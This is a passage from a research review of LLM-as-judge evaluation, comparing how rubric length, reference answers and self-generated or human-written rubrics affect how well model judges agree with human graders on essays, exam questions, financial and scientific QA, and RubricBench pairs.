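For some criteria, the choice of judge mattered far more than the prompt. On logical correctness, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the human grades, while Llama 3 70B and Phi-3 had about half that. Only GPT-4 gave incorrect solutions low scores. The others mostly rated them as very good, and a more detailed description of correctness won't help a judge that can't find the mistake.

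In the published version, Murugadoss and colleagues scored one output at a time and kept their prompts simple, so their results don't cover pairwise comparison or the long, carefully tuned rubrics some companies use.

### How far the task matters

Even with the full rubric, GPT-4 Turbo's scores had an average correlation of 0.469 with the human grades, so they account for only about a fifth of the variation in those grades (0.469² ≈ 0.22). The correlation varied widely, from 0.68 on logical correctness to 0.32 on the engagement criteria.

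Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges*, measured this variation on a larger scale. They tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 graded items. For most datasets, they gave the models the human graders' instructions. Where those were unavailable, they wrote a prompt from the task description and definitions in the dataset's original paper, so the models had fairly full guidance throughout.

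GPT-4o's rank correlation with human grades ranged from 0.17 on a set of Chinese-to-English translations to 0.82 on solutions to math word problems. It was 0.78 for recipes, 0.59 for news summaries in the NewsRoom dataset, and 0.22 for one set of conversations. By comparison, the full rubric in Murugadoss and colleagues' experiment changed no judge's average by more than 0.06. A good rubric alone is therefore little help in predicting how well a judge will agree with people on a new task.

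Some of that variation comes from the human grades. On Topical Chat, three people graded each reply, and their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.08. If a single grader is that unreliable, the average of three grades has a reliability of about 0.21, and even an error-free judge's scores would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with that average. The judges in Murugadoss and colleagues' study had an average correlation of about 0.42 on this dataset with all three prompts. If they were compared with the same human ratings, no rubric could have added much.

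Bavaresco and colleagues put the ceiling for Topical Chat higher, at 0.56, by correlating one grader's ratings with the average of all the graders. This estimate is too high because each grader's own ratings make up a third of that average. Even three people who graded at random would reach a correlation of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58.

How a study handles failed answers also affects its results. On SummEval, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.35, well below the 0.54 of Mixtral-8x22B, an open model usually considered weaker. But Mixtral gave a usable answer to every prompt, while GPT-4o did so for only 87% of them, perhaps because the researchers limited it to five tokens. They replaced the missing grades with random ones.

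JUDGE-BENCH also includes a small test of shorter and longer instructions. For two translation datasets, the researchers shortened the descriptions of a good translation. The judges' correlation with human ratings fell by 0.02 to 0.07 in five of six comparisons and rose by 0.06 in the other. For a dataset on the safety of chatbot replies, the researchers explained safety at greater length, and two of three judges then agreed less with the experts. All of these judges agreed so little with people to begin with that the changes aren't evidence for either shorter or longer instructions.

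### 12,100 English exam essays

Student essays are a good test of short instructions because schools and exam boards already have detailed rubrics for them. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) used 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. Experts had graded the essays with a five-point rubric, and the dataset groups their grades into low, medium and high.

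The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B. Apart from Llama, these were the small, cheap models of their families, so the study is a limited test of what strong judges need. Each judge graded every essay with three different instructions:

- **No rubric.** "Rate the response on a scale of 0 to 5."
- **Short rubric.** 78 words, with one line for each score. An essay that covers the topic but lacks depth or clarity, for instance, gets a 3.
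- **Full rubric.** The official 375-word version.

The no-rubric prompt still described the task as rating answers to a high-stakes English exam for second-language learners, so the judge could draw on whatever it had learned about such exams. The prompt template also included an instruction to follow "the rubric below". If Yoshida left that instruction in the no-rubric version, it referred to a rubric that wasn't there, which may have hurt the judge's grading.

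For Claude, Llama and GPT-4o-mini, the full rubric added almost nothing to the short one. Quadratic weighted kappa rose by less than 0.01 for Claude and Llama. Those gains were statistically significant, as very small differences can be with 12,100 essays, but they have no practical value. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference wasn't significant. All three models did significantly better with either rubric than with none, but Gemini's kappa fell as the rubric became more detailed.

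The full rubric also roughly doubled the length of the judge's prompt. The average prompt for Claude, including the essay, was 533 tokens with no rubric, 665 with the short rubric and 1,077 with the full one.

Yoshida concludes that a short rubric is enough for most of these models but that none is ready to grade alone. Kappa was around 0.6, while experts typically reach 0.8 to 0.9 with one another.

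### Did the short instruction get a fair test?

Yoshida had to convert the judges' scores to the three levels of the human grades: low for scores below 3, medium for 3, and high for scores above 3. These cut-offs suit a judge with a rubric, because both rubrics describe what a 3 looks like. Without a rubric, nothing connects a 3 to the experts' medium level.

The choice of cut-offs can change a judge's kappa even when its ranking of the essays stays the same. Suppose experts rate two essays low, two medium and two high, and a judge's score of 3 counts as medium. A judge that scores the essays 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 matches the experts exactly, so its kappa is 1. Another judge ranks them identically but scores each one point higher. That puts two essays in medium and four in high, and its kappa is only 0.5. Counting 4 as medium instead would raise it to 1.

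A difference in scale would explain why 78 words of rubric helped three of the judges and another 297 words hardly helped. A short rubric is enough to fix the meaning of each score, so extra detail adds little. Gemini's results also fit this explanation. Yoshida found that Gemini gave higher scores as the rubric grew longer, which moved its scores away from the experts' scores, but it may have ranked the essays just as well.

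The other three judges didn't show that upward drift, so a shift in scale is only a possible explanation for their results. One could test it by setting the cut-offs separately for each instruction on a sample of human-graded essays, then comparing kappas on the remaining essays. A rank correlation between the raw scores and the three human levels would also help. Until someone does this, the study gives stronger support for cutting most of a long rubric than for removing it entirely.

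### A repeat with newer judges

Yoshida also worked on the study that came closest to repeating the comparison, *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025). It tested five models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,100 TOEFL essays and 179 essays from ASAP, a collection of student writing. The models graded with an official rubric, a simplified one, and a single sentence that gave only the scale. The study's main aim was to let the judge improve its own rubric. The judge graded a batch of essays, compared its scores and reasons with the human grades, and rewrote the rubric, keeping a new version only if it raised kappa on a separate set.

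The table gives their kappas before and after this process. They report one set of figures for the comparison and don't name the judge.

| Starting rubric | TOEFL, before | TOEFL, after | ASAP, before | ASAP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Simplified | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Official | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

On the TOEFL essays, the one-sentence instruction performed within 0.02 of both rubrics before any refinement, even though the researchers again reduced the scores to three levels with fixed cut-offs. Either this judge happened to use the scale much as the experts did, or it had already learned what the exam requires.

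The ASAP results are less favorable to the short instruction. The judge had to match the human graders on a six-point scale, and it did poorly with every starting rubric. The simplified rubric again did better than the official one, but the one-sentence instruction did worst. The exact order is uncertain because there were only 179 essays.

Refinement made a much larger difference on ASAP than the choice of starting rubric did. The judge used 200 human-graded essays to write a new rubric, which included explicit rules for when to give a particular score. It ended with a higher kappa when it started from one sentence than when it started from the official rubric. This suggests that the judge had mostly lacked information about how these graders awarded marks, and that the official rubric didn't supply it. So a detailed rubric can help a great deal, provided its details come from the grades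 the judge is supposed to reproduce. Refinement helped four of the five models on ASAP but only two on TOEFL.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that representative examples and added context raised agreement between model judges and people on essay scoring and instruction following, while more complex criteria tended to lower it. Han and Kim, whose tests included news summaries, found that clearer rubrics made model judges agree more with one another but not with people.

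### A rubric that seemed to help

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for a detailed rubric. It describes a system that grades essays and suggests revisions. To check the system's scores, the researchers had two English tutors grade 96 student essays with a rubric for content, organization, vocabulary and language use. GPT-4.1's total scores had a weighted kappa of 0.88 with the tutors' when it used the same rubric, and 0.76 in a version that the researchers call text-only.

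Despite the name, the text-only judge's prompt listed the same four criteria, explained each in a line, and included a general four-point scale from "needs improvement" to "excellent". The judge then had to give one overall score from 0 to 100. The comparison is therefore between two fairly detailed sets of instructions, and it doesn't show how GPT-4.1 would do if told only to rate the essay's quality.

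The two versions also calculated the total differently. With the rubric, GPT-4.1 graded each criterion separately from 1 to 4, and a program combined the grades with fixed weights. An essay with a 2 on every criterion gets 50 out of 100. The text-only judge chose the total itself, and it could easily give 65 to an essay that it considered satisfactory on everything. That difference would count as an error under weighted kappa even if both versions ranked the essays identically. Some of the 0.12 gap may therefore come from how the totals were calculated. A fairer test would combine the text-only judge's grades for the four criteria using the same formula.

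Even a high kappa depends on the essays and the experts who graded them. Bai and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 with the rubric on a second set of 640 essays, written by learners of English and graded by different experts. The kappa for the total score on this set was 0.68. Changing the essays and graders affected kappa more than replacing the rubric with the text-only prompt had.

### What current judges do with an official rubric

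Even with a full rubric, current models use the scale differently from people. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, gave 22 models the official rubric for ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. The 18 open models each graded 1,000 essays from 1 to 6. The best, GLM-5.2, had a weighted kappa of 0.604, compared with 0.745 between human graders.

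All of the open models avoided the ends of the scale. Essays that people had given a 6 received 4.00 from the models on average, and essays with a 1 received 2.15. The models' average scores ranged from half a point below the human average to a quarter of a point above it. Even with the official rubric, which describes every score, the models didn't use the scale as the human graders did.

The leading commercial models did better. Claude Fable 5.1 had a kappa of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.734, both close to human agreement. These figures come from only 50 essays, and the 95% confidence interval for Fable runs from 0.588 to 0.853. The 50 essays may also have been easier to grade than the rest, since MiniMax-M2.7, an open model, scored 0.61 on them but 0.50 on the full set of 1,000.

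Rangel and Davalos also tried the remedy that Yoshida's cut-offs need, using human-graded essays to reset the boundaries between a judge's scores. When they tested the new boundaries on other essays, the best single model did not improve. It reached 0.538 with 100 graded essays and 0.601 with 400, compared with 0.604 originally. The model gave only whole numbers, mostly between 2 and 4, so there were few places to put a boundary. Yoshida's judges had six possible scores for three levels, which leaves more room for adjustment, but new cut-offs might not have fixed the no-rubric condition's results either.

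The researchers got much better results with a different correction, which averaged the scores of the three best open models, added essay length, and fitted the combination to human grades. It reached 0.716 with 25 graded essays and 0.758 with 100. Length alone reached 0.688, higher than any open model with the rubric. Human grades correlated with length at 0.73, compared with 0.42 for the typical model's scores.

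Longer essays may be better, or human graders may overvalue length. If graders overvalue length, the models are right in some of their disagreements with people, and a rubric that removed those disagreements would make the models worse judges of writing. A school that added length to its scoring formula would also give students a reason to pad their essays.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of conditions from either Murugadoss and colleagues or Yoshida with the leading models of 2026. Rangel and Davalos gave every model the official rubric, so their results don't show how much the rubric contributed to Fable 5.1's near-human agreement. Grading the same 1,000 essays again with a one-sentence instruction instead of the rubric would largely answer that question, and it would cost less than $10 per model at the prices they report for open models.

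## Does the judge need grading criteria, or only the right answer?

When a question has a correct answer, the judge needs that answer far more than it needs grading criteria. Separating the effect of the answer from the effect of the criteria requires problems with an answer key, such as bookkeeping problems, so experiments on essays can't do it. In bookkeeping, a judge can be told exactly how many marks each step earns and still be unable to tell whether the final figure is right.

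### Why grading can mean solving

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to find her expense for 2023. The lease costs $21,000 in total, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for nine months is $7,875. A response that gives $3,000, the amount she paid in 2023, can look just as professional. A judge without the correct answer has to do the calculation itself to catch the mistake.

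Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, express this idea as a formula. They assume that the judge privately works out its own answer, which is right with probability c, and accepts a response only if the two match. If there are k possible answers and the judge's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, it accepts a correct response with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 - c)/(k - 1). The probability that it scores a random correct response above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is then

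$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A judge that can solve 70% of a set of four-option questions accepts 70% of the correct responses and 10% of the wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.80. If it solves only 25%, the rate expected from guessing, its AUC is 0.5. With free-text answers, two wrong answers rarely match, so the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2, where c is the share of questions the judge can solve. The first judge's AUC then rises to about 0.85.

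Shared mistakes make it harder for the judge to tell correct responses from wrong ones. Suppose a judge solves 40% of the questions, but whenever a response is wrong, there is a 40% chance that the judge made the same mistake. It then accepts correct and wrong responses at the same rate. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so Chen, Wei and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit.

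In one test, judges scored responses while a separate checker, which had the answers, decided which responses were right. The scores were usable on factual questions and graduate-level science but no better than chance on research mathematics, where the judges could solve very few problems. By the same formula, a model that can solve most research problems should grade them well.

Such a test can also make a judge look better than it is. Hard questions get more wrong responses, so a judge can do better than chance without reading the responses if it gives low scores whenever a question looks hard. Chen, Wei and colleagues avoid this by comparing correct and wrong responses to the same question.

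The formula doesn't apply when checking is easier than solving. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 17 × 23 = 391, even if they couldn't have factored 391. Likewise, a judge may spot a wrong unit or an invalid proof step in work it couldn't have produced.

### Questions the judge could not answer

*No Free Labels* tests the link between solving and grading by having the same models do both. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions and answers, spending about an hour on each pair, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three human graders marked each response, failing it if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

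Five of the six models then judged only whether a response was correct. They had no reference answer, one they had written themselves, or one written by a human expert. The table shows kappa with the human graders for three of the judges.

| Judge | Had the judge answered correctly? | No reference | Own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
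| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. Part of that gap could come from the mix of correct and incorrect responses, since the other models probably also failed many of the questions GPT-4o failed, and kappa falls when one verdict dominates. But giving GPT-4o the expert's answer raised its kappa to 0.81 on those same responses, so the mix can't be the main cause.

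Writing its own answer first helped GPT-4o judge only the questions it could solve. In pairwise comparisons between a correct and a wrong response, its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on those questions but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on the rest. If the judge's own answer is wrong, using it as a reference makes the judge more likely to reject the correct response.

This limits the remedy Zheng and colleagues found for mathematics, which was to have GPT-4 write a reference answer before grading. Krumdick and colleagues checked MT-Bench's GPT-4 references for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

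They also varied the quality of the reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was about the same with no reference (0.46) as with a reference taken from another question (0.50). An expert's answer raised it to 0.69, and a GPT-4o answer that humans had confirmed to be correct raised it to 0.61. Inserting an error into the expert's answer lowered kappa to 0.21, so a slightly wrong reference can be much worse than none.

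Confirmed model answers worked nearly as well as expert ones, so experts may not have to write every answer key from scratch. This saves the most effort on questions a model can already solve, but those are also the questions where a judge needs the key least.

All of these judges date from 2024. GPT-4o, the best of them, got only 68% of the finance questions right. The experiment also held the criteria fixed, so it measures how much an answer key helps, but not whether criteria would help a judge that already has the key.

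### Removing the criteria, then the answer

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested the criteria and the answer key separately. The experiment shows that grading needs what this report calls an answer key. Lin uses "rubric" in the title because the paper applies that word to the whole scoring standard, including the official answer and any criteria and score levels.

The study used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations from 2024 to 2026, in subjects from Chinese to chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the questions and scoring standards from the published exam files. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The same six configurations also served as judges, grading every set of answers three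 times.

With the full scoring standard, the choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%. Raising Luna's effort when it wrote answers increased its average score from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, but raising a judge's effort changed the scores it gave by less than 0.01. Sol and Claude Opus 5, two stronger and more expensive models, gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper judges.

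Lin then took the twelve questions with the most detailed scoring standards and had the six cheaper judges grade the responses again with less information, under two conditions. The first removed the criteria and score levels but kept the official answer. The second left only the question and the response. Reliability here is the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement among the judges.

| What the judge saw | Reliability | Spread between writers, compared with the full standard |
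|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 68% |

The spread is the median for the five questions on which the writers' scores really differed. Removing the criteria left both measures about the same. Removing the answer as well made the judges less reliable and more generous, raising scores by 0.074 of full marks. The judges' reasoning effort also began to matter. Without the answer, Luna's scores differed from the full-standard consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. This is consistent with the judges now having to solve the questions themselves.

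The results on individual questions fit that explanation. A mathematics question and a civics question, whose answers a judge could work out itself, kept their full spread without the key. On the questions that a judge could check only against the key, the spread fell to between 30% and 36%.

Two earlier results support the same conclusion. Thakur and colleagues gave their judges the answers to trivia questions, and longer guidelines made little difference to the best judges. In Gunjal and colleagues' training experiment, a reference answer alone produced most of the gain that physicians' rubrics did. Some of the benefit that researchers credit to rubrics may therefore come from the answers they contain.

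But Lin's result is weaker evidence against the need for criteria than the nearly equal reliabilities suggest. Only five questions separated the writers, and the judges graded each answer once in the reduced conditions. Three of the twelve questions were essays for which the examiners publish no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judges with neither. The essay scores changed little, but even with a 26-level rubric, the judges had put the six writers' essays within 0.04 of one another. The models may have written equally good essays, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

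The same problem affects six questions, most of them essays, for which the source published no criteria. Reliability on them was only 0.466 because the judges gave all the answers nearly the same score. The judges disagreed with one another about as much as they did on other questions, so the low reliability is not strong evidence that they need criteria.

No human graded any of the answers, so the experiment can't show that the judges were right. Six judges could all give too much credit to the same half-correct answer and still have high reliability. As a check, Lin included a blank set of answers, which always scored zero, and a set of the official answers, which averaged 0.990. These results are reassuring, but the test was fairly easy because the judges had been given the official answers.

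### Do stronger judges manage without a key?

The two stronger models in Lin's experiment graded only with the full scoring standard, so their results don't show whether they could have done without the key. Two other results give some reason to think they could. Without a reference answer, GPT-4 outperformed other judges by a large margin on logical correctness, and the best judge that Norman and colleagues tested did well on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

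*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested a leading model as a judge with and without an answer key and found that the key made a very large difference. The 755 questions were about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a certain type of device. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 experimental records. Six question-answering systems, all built on the small open model Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 responses, of which only 20.4% were correct. The table shows the judges' agreement with the computed answers, measured by kappa.

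| Judge | With the correct answer | With retrieved material | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

Without the answer key, Opus 5.5 accepted 11% of the wrong responses and rejected 31% of the correct ones, but it still ranked the six systems fairly well. The two Qwen judges gave first place to the worst system, a model that answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time.

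Opus 5.5 did worst on responses from a system that queried the database of records. Without the correct answer, it accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong responses, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text. When it could see the queries and their results, the figure fell to 26.0%, because it then caught errors such as calculating a mean instead of a median or counting the wrong materials. With the correct answer, it accepted 0.8%.

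These questions are an especially hard test of judging without an answer key, because the judge can't deduce the median of hundreds of measurements it hasn't seen. The retrieved passages barely helped Opus 5.5 because each response came with at most eight, far too few to calculate that median. The low kappa therefore reflects missing data more than weak reasoning, and a more capable model would have the same problem unless it could query the records. A strong judge may do much better on a physics problem that it can solve from the question alone.

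Even then, a high average can hide failures on the cases that matter most. The formula in *Competence, Not Accuracy* gives an AUC of about 0.98 for a judge that solves 95% of a set of free-text problems. On the remaining 5%, the judge does no better than chance unless it can check a response without solving the problem. The strongest models may differ only on these hardest problems, so a judge that grades school exercises almost perfectly could still be unable to determine which of two leading models is better at mathematics.

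Judges without an answer key also tend to be too lenient. Lin's judges and both Qwen judges gave too much credit. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) reports the same tendency in experiments in three languages.

### What an answer key leaves open

A judge given a reference answer may not follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with others and found that judges often failed to grade by the reference when it contradicted their own knowledge. Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges recognize that a reference was wrong and overrule it. Overruling the reference is useful if it contains a mistake, but harmful if it is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, as may happen with a question about a recent change in the law.

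A reference can also mislead the judge when many outputs would be acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) had judges look for errors in news summaries. The judges' complaints were more precise when they saw the original article, but also showing them a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judges may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. For a summary, the article is the closest thing to an answer key, because it shows which claims are true without implying that only one summary is correct.

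Criteria are most likely to matter when the judge has to give partial credit. For *Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025), people labeled 330 responses to questions about companies' climate reports as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, then graded the same responses with access to the experts' answers. It gave the same label as the human in only 68.7% of cases, which works out to a kappa of about 0.51.

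Most of the disagreement was about what counts as incomplete. The human and the judge labeled 103 responses differently, and in 81 of those cases one of them had called the response incomplete. In the other 22, one called the response correct and the other called it incorrect. An expert's answer may contain five details without showing which of them a response must include, and a grading criterion could specify that. Mankour and colleagues didn't test whether such a criterion would have helped.

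Claude was also stricter than the people. It marked down 54 responses that they had called correct and accepted only 18 that they hadn't. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on legal questions that have an official answer. The judge and the human graders agreed on 88.3% of responses, and in nearly all the other cases the judge rejected a response that the humans accepted. Some of the rejected responses were consistent with the facts but less specific than the judge required.

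Criteria may have helped a little with such cases in Lin's experiment. The gap between the six judges' highest and lowest scores for the same answer averaged 12.2% of full marks with the criteria and 14.5% with only the official answer.

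## Can a strong model work out unstated requirements for itself?

Strong models often miss unstated requirements when they judge pairs of responses chosen to be misleading. Writing their own rubric first hardly helps, but they do much better with a rubric written by people. It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary outputs, because the main test is unusually hard and the human rubrics may reflect the same preferences as the test's labels.

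In an example from *RubricBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for generic Java code to convert all SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database with its own query language, which isn't realistic. One response gave a partial converter but claimed it handled everything. The other said that full coverage wasn't feasible and offered code for a stated subset. Human graders preferred the second. Their rubric required a response to admit the problem, say which queries it supports, and implement those.

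A model's own rubric for the same request required a particular parsing library and programming pattern that the user hadn't mentioned. It also included "all cases" as a literal requirement, so the response that falsely claimed to be complete won. Most strong models would probably identify the task as unrealistic if asked directly, but this model's rubric had no criterion that reflected this.

Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded a response that asked for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic and rewarded a response that assumed 3%.

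### Three conditions and 1,147 pairs

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets, each labeled with the response people preferred. The requests cover chat, instruction following, coding, science and safety. Zhou and colleagues kept pairs in which the request was complex and surface features, such as length, format or tone, could mislead a judge. Expert annotators then wrote a checklist for each request.

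The judges chose between the responses under three conditions. With no rubric, they received a generic instruction to pick the response that better followed the user's instructions and answered the question. With a self-generated rubric, they first wrote a checklist from the request alone, then compared the responses item by item. In the third condition, they used the human checklist. The table shows how often they chose the labeled response.

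| Judge | No rubric | Self-generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

With this many pairs, the margin of error is about three points, so GPT-5.1's 51.5% is indistinguishable from chance. Self-generated rubrics added less than five points for the five judges that started above 50%. Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points for every judge, including the strongest.

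Zhou and colleagues conclude that the judges can apply good criteria but can't find them. To check this, they had two people judge 100 of the pairs. The people chose the labeled response 92% of the time with the human rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. A Gemini judge scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. A bad rubric therefore misleads people as well. However, the two people never judged without a rubric, so the experiment doesn't show how obvious the better response would be to someone who didn't have one.

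### What the generated checklists missed

Zhou and colleagues compared five methods of generating checklists. The best recovered 53.8% of the human criteria and the worst 26.3%. Depending on the method, 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion, and the researchers call these "hallucinated".

That label is too harsh. The matching rule rejected any criterion that was clearly broader than the human one, and a long checklist will always contain unmatched items. If the human list has five criteria and a model recovers all five in a list of 15, two thirds of its criteria are still unmatched. Claude Haiku 4.5 also rated how necessary each criterion was, and it gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the models' criteria and 10.1% of the human ones, a much smaller difference.

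The omissions probably matter more. Gemini 3 Flash reached 58.0% with its own full checklist, 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, and 85.3% with eight human criteria.

Generating more rubrics didn't make the judges more accurate. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Two rounds of revision changed each judge's accuracy by at most one point. A model that overlooks a requirement in one rubric will probably overlook it in others.

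Even with human rubrics, most of the judges chose the wrong response in 15% to 18% of pairs. In one case, the judge noted that a response failed the requirement for a complete, reusable piece of code, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. In another case, neither response met an essential requirement, and the judge counted how many items each had passed. When both responses passed every item, one judge invented a tie-breaker. Some of the errors came from the rubrics or labels, not the judges. On the 100 pairs that people also judged, the people disagreed with the label 8% of the time and the Gemini judge disagreed 17% of the time, so the rubrics or labels perhaps caused half of Gemini's errors.

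### How the pairs lower the scores

Zhou and colleagues selected misleading pairs, so an accuracy of 57% doesn't describe how a judge performs on typical outputs. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on RubricBench and three more general benchmarks. With no rubric, it chose the preferred response 55.2% of the time on RubricBench and 87.0% on the others.

Self-generated rubrics lowered the judge's accuracy on the general benchmarks to 78.5%. The prompt told the judge to use only the rubric, so it had to ignore any strength or fault the rubric left out. On ordinary pairs, the judge evidently did better relying on its overall impression than on its own list of criteria.

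Sun and colleagues also repeated the first two conditions of RubricBench with several judges. Five of them averaged 57.4% accuracy without a rubric and 57.3% with one they generated themselves, so the small benefit found in the original study did not appear. GPT-5.4, not among those five, scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own. Human rubrics still gave a large advantage, with GPT-OSS-120B reaching 83.1%.

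GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% without a rubric, well above its 40.2% in the original study, although the two studies used nearly identical prompts. They may have handled response order or unusable verdicts differently. This gap makes the low original score weak evidence that surface features misled GPT-4o-mini.

The no-rubric prompt was reasonably fair to the judge. It required a written comparison before the verdict and included a warning against being influenced by length. But it didn't instruct the judge to work out what the user needed before comparing the responses. That instruction would be easy to add and much less detailed than a rubric.

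The self-generated condition is also a narrow test of whether a model can work out requirements, because the judge had to write its checklist before seeing either response. A reader may not realize that a request is impossible until a response points it out.

### Whether the human rubrics share the labels' preferences

The gain from human rubrics would mean less if the rubrics and the labels reflected the same personal preferences. According to Zhou and colleagues, the annotators derived the criteria strictly from the instructions. But some criteria closely match the difference between the two responses. For example, when a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction, one response gave suggestions and the other gave a revised text. The human rubric required a revised text and ruled out an analysis. A careful annotator could have inferred this requirement from the request alone, so the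 match doesn't prove that the criterion was written after seeing the responses.

On questions of policy, though, a judge may be unable to work out the criterion by reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash chose the labeled response in 25.3% of the safety pairs with its own rubrics, compared with 91.3% with human rubrics. In one pair, the request was for a detailed, fetishistic description of a real celebrity's body. The human rubric required a refusal, while the model's rubric checked that the response included the requested details.

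Most people would agree with the human rubric there, but whether a system should refuse a borderline request depends on its operator's policy. A judge that doesn't know the policy can't work it out from the request. Stating the policy in one sentence might produce much of the same improvement, in which case the judge needed that rule rather than a detailed rubric.

### Writing the rubric after seeing answers

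A model writes better criteria when it sees sample responses first. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, researchers at Meta tested this on JudgeBench and on a large set of human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and judged the pairs of responses.

| Rubric for GPT-4o | JudgeBench | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
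| Written after seeing eight sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| The same, then refined | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Rubrics written from the request alone made GPT-4o a worse judge on both. Some of that loss may come from ties, since a checklist produces a tie when both responses pass the same items. A judge that had to choose would get about half of those pairs right.

If more than two of the eight responses satisfy a criterion, the refinement step uses a model to split it into narrower ones that better separate the responses. The method also reduces the weight of overlapping criteria and discards criteria that favor a weak model's responses over GPT-4o's. Discarding these gives the judge outside information about which responses are probably better.

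Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o, wrote half of the samples, so part of GPT-4o's improvement on JudgeBench may come from correct answers in them. The samples didn't help Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 57.4% on JudgeBench without a rubric and 56.0% with one based on samples, though refinement raised its score to 64.8%.

These gains haven't carried over to RubricBench. When Sun and colleagues rebuilt the method and used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it reached 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% the same judge reached with an ordinary self-generated rubric. Building the rubrics also took 273,232 separate checks of sample responses against criteria.

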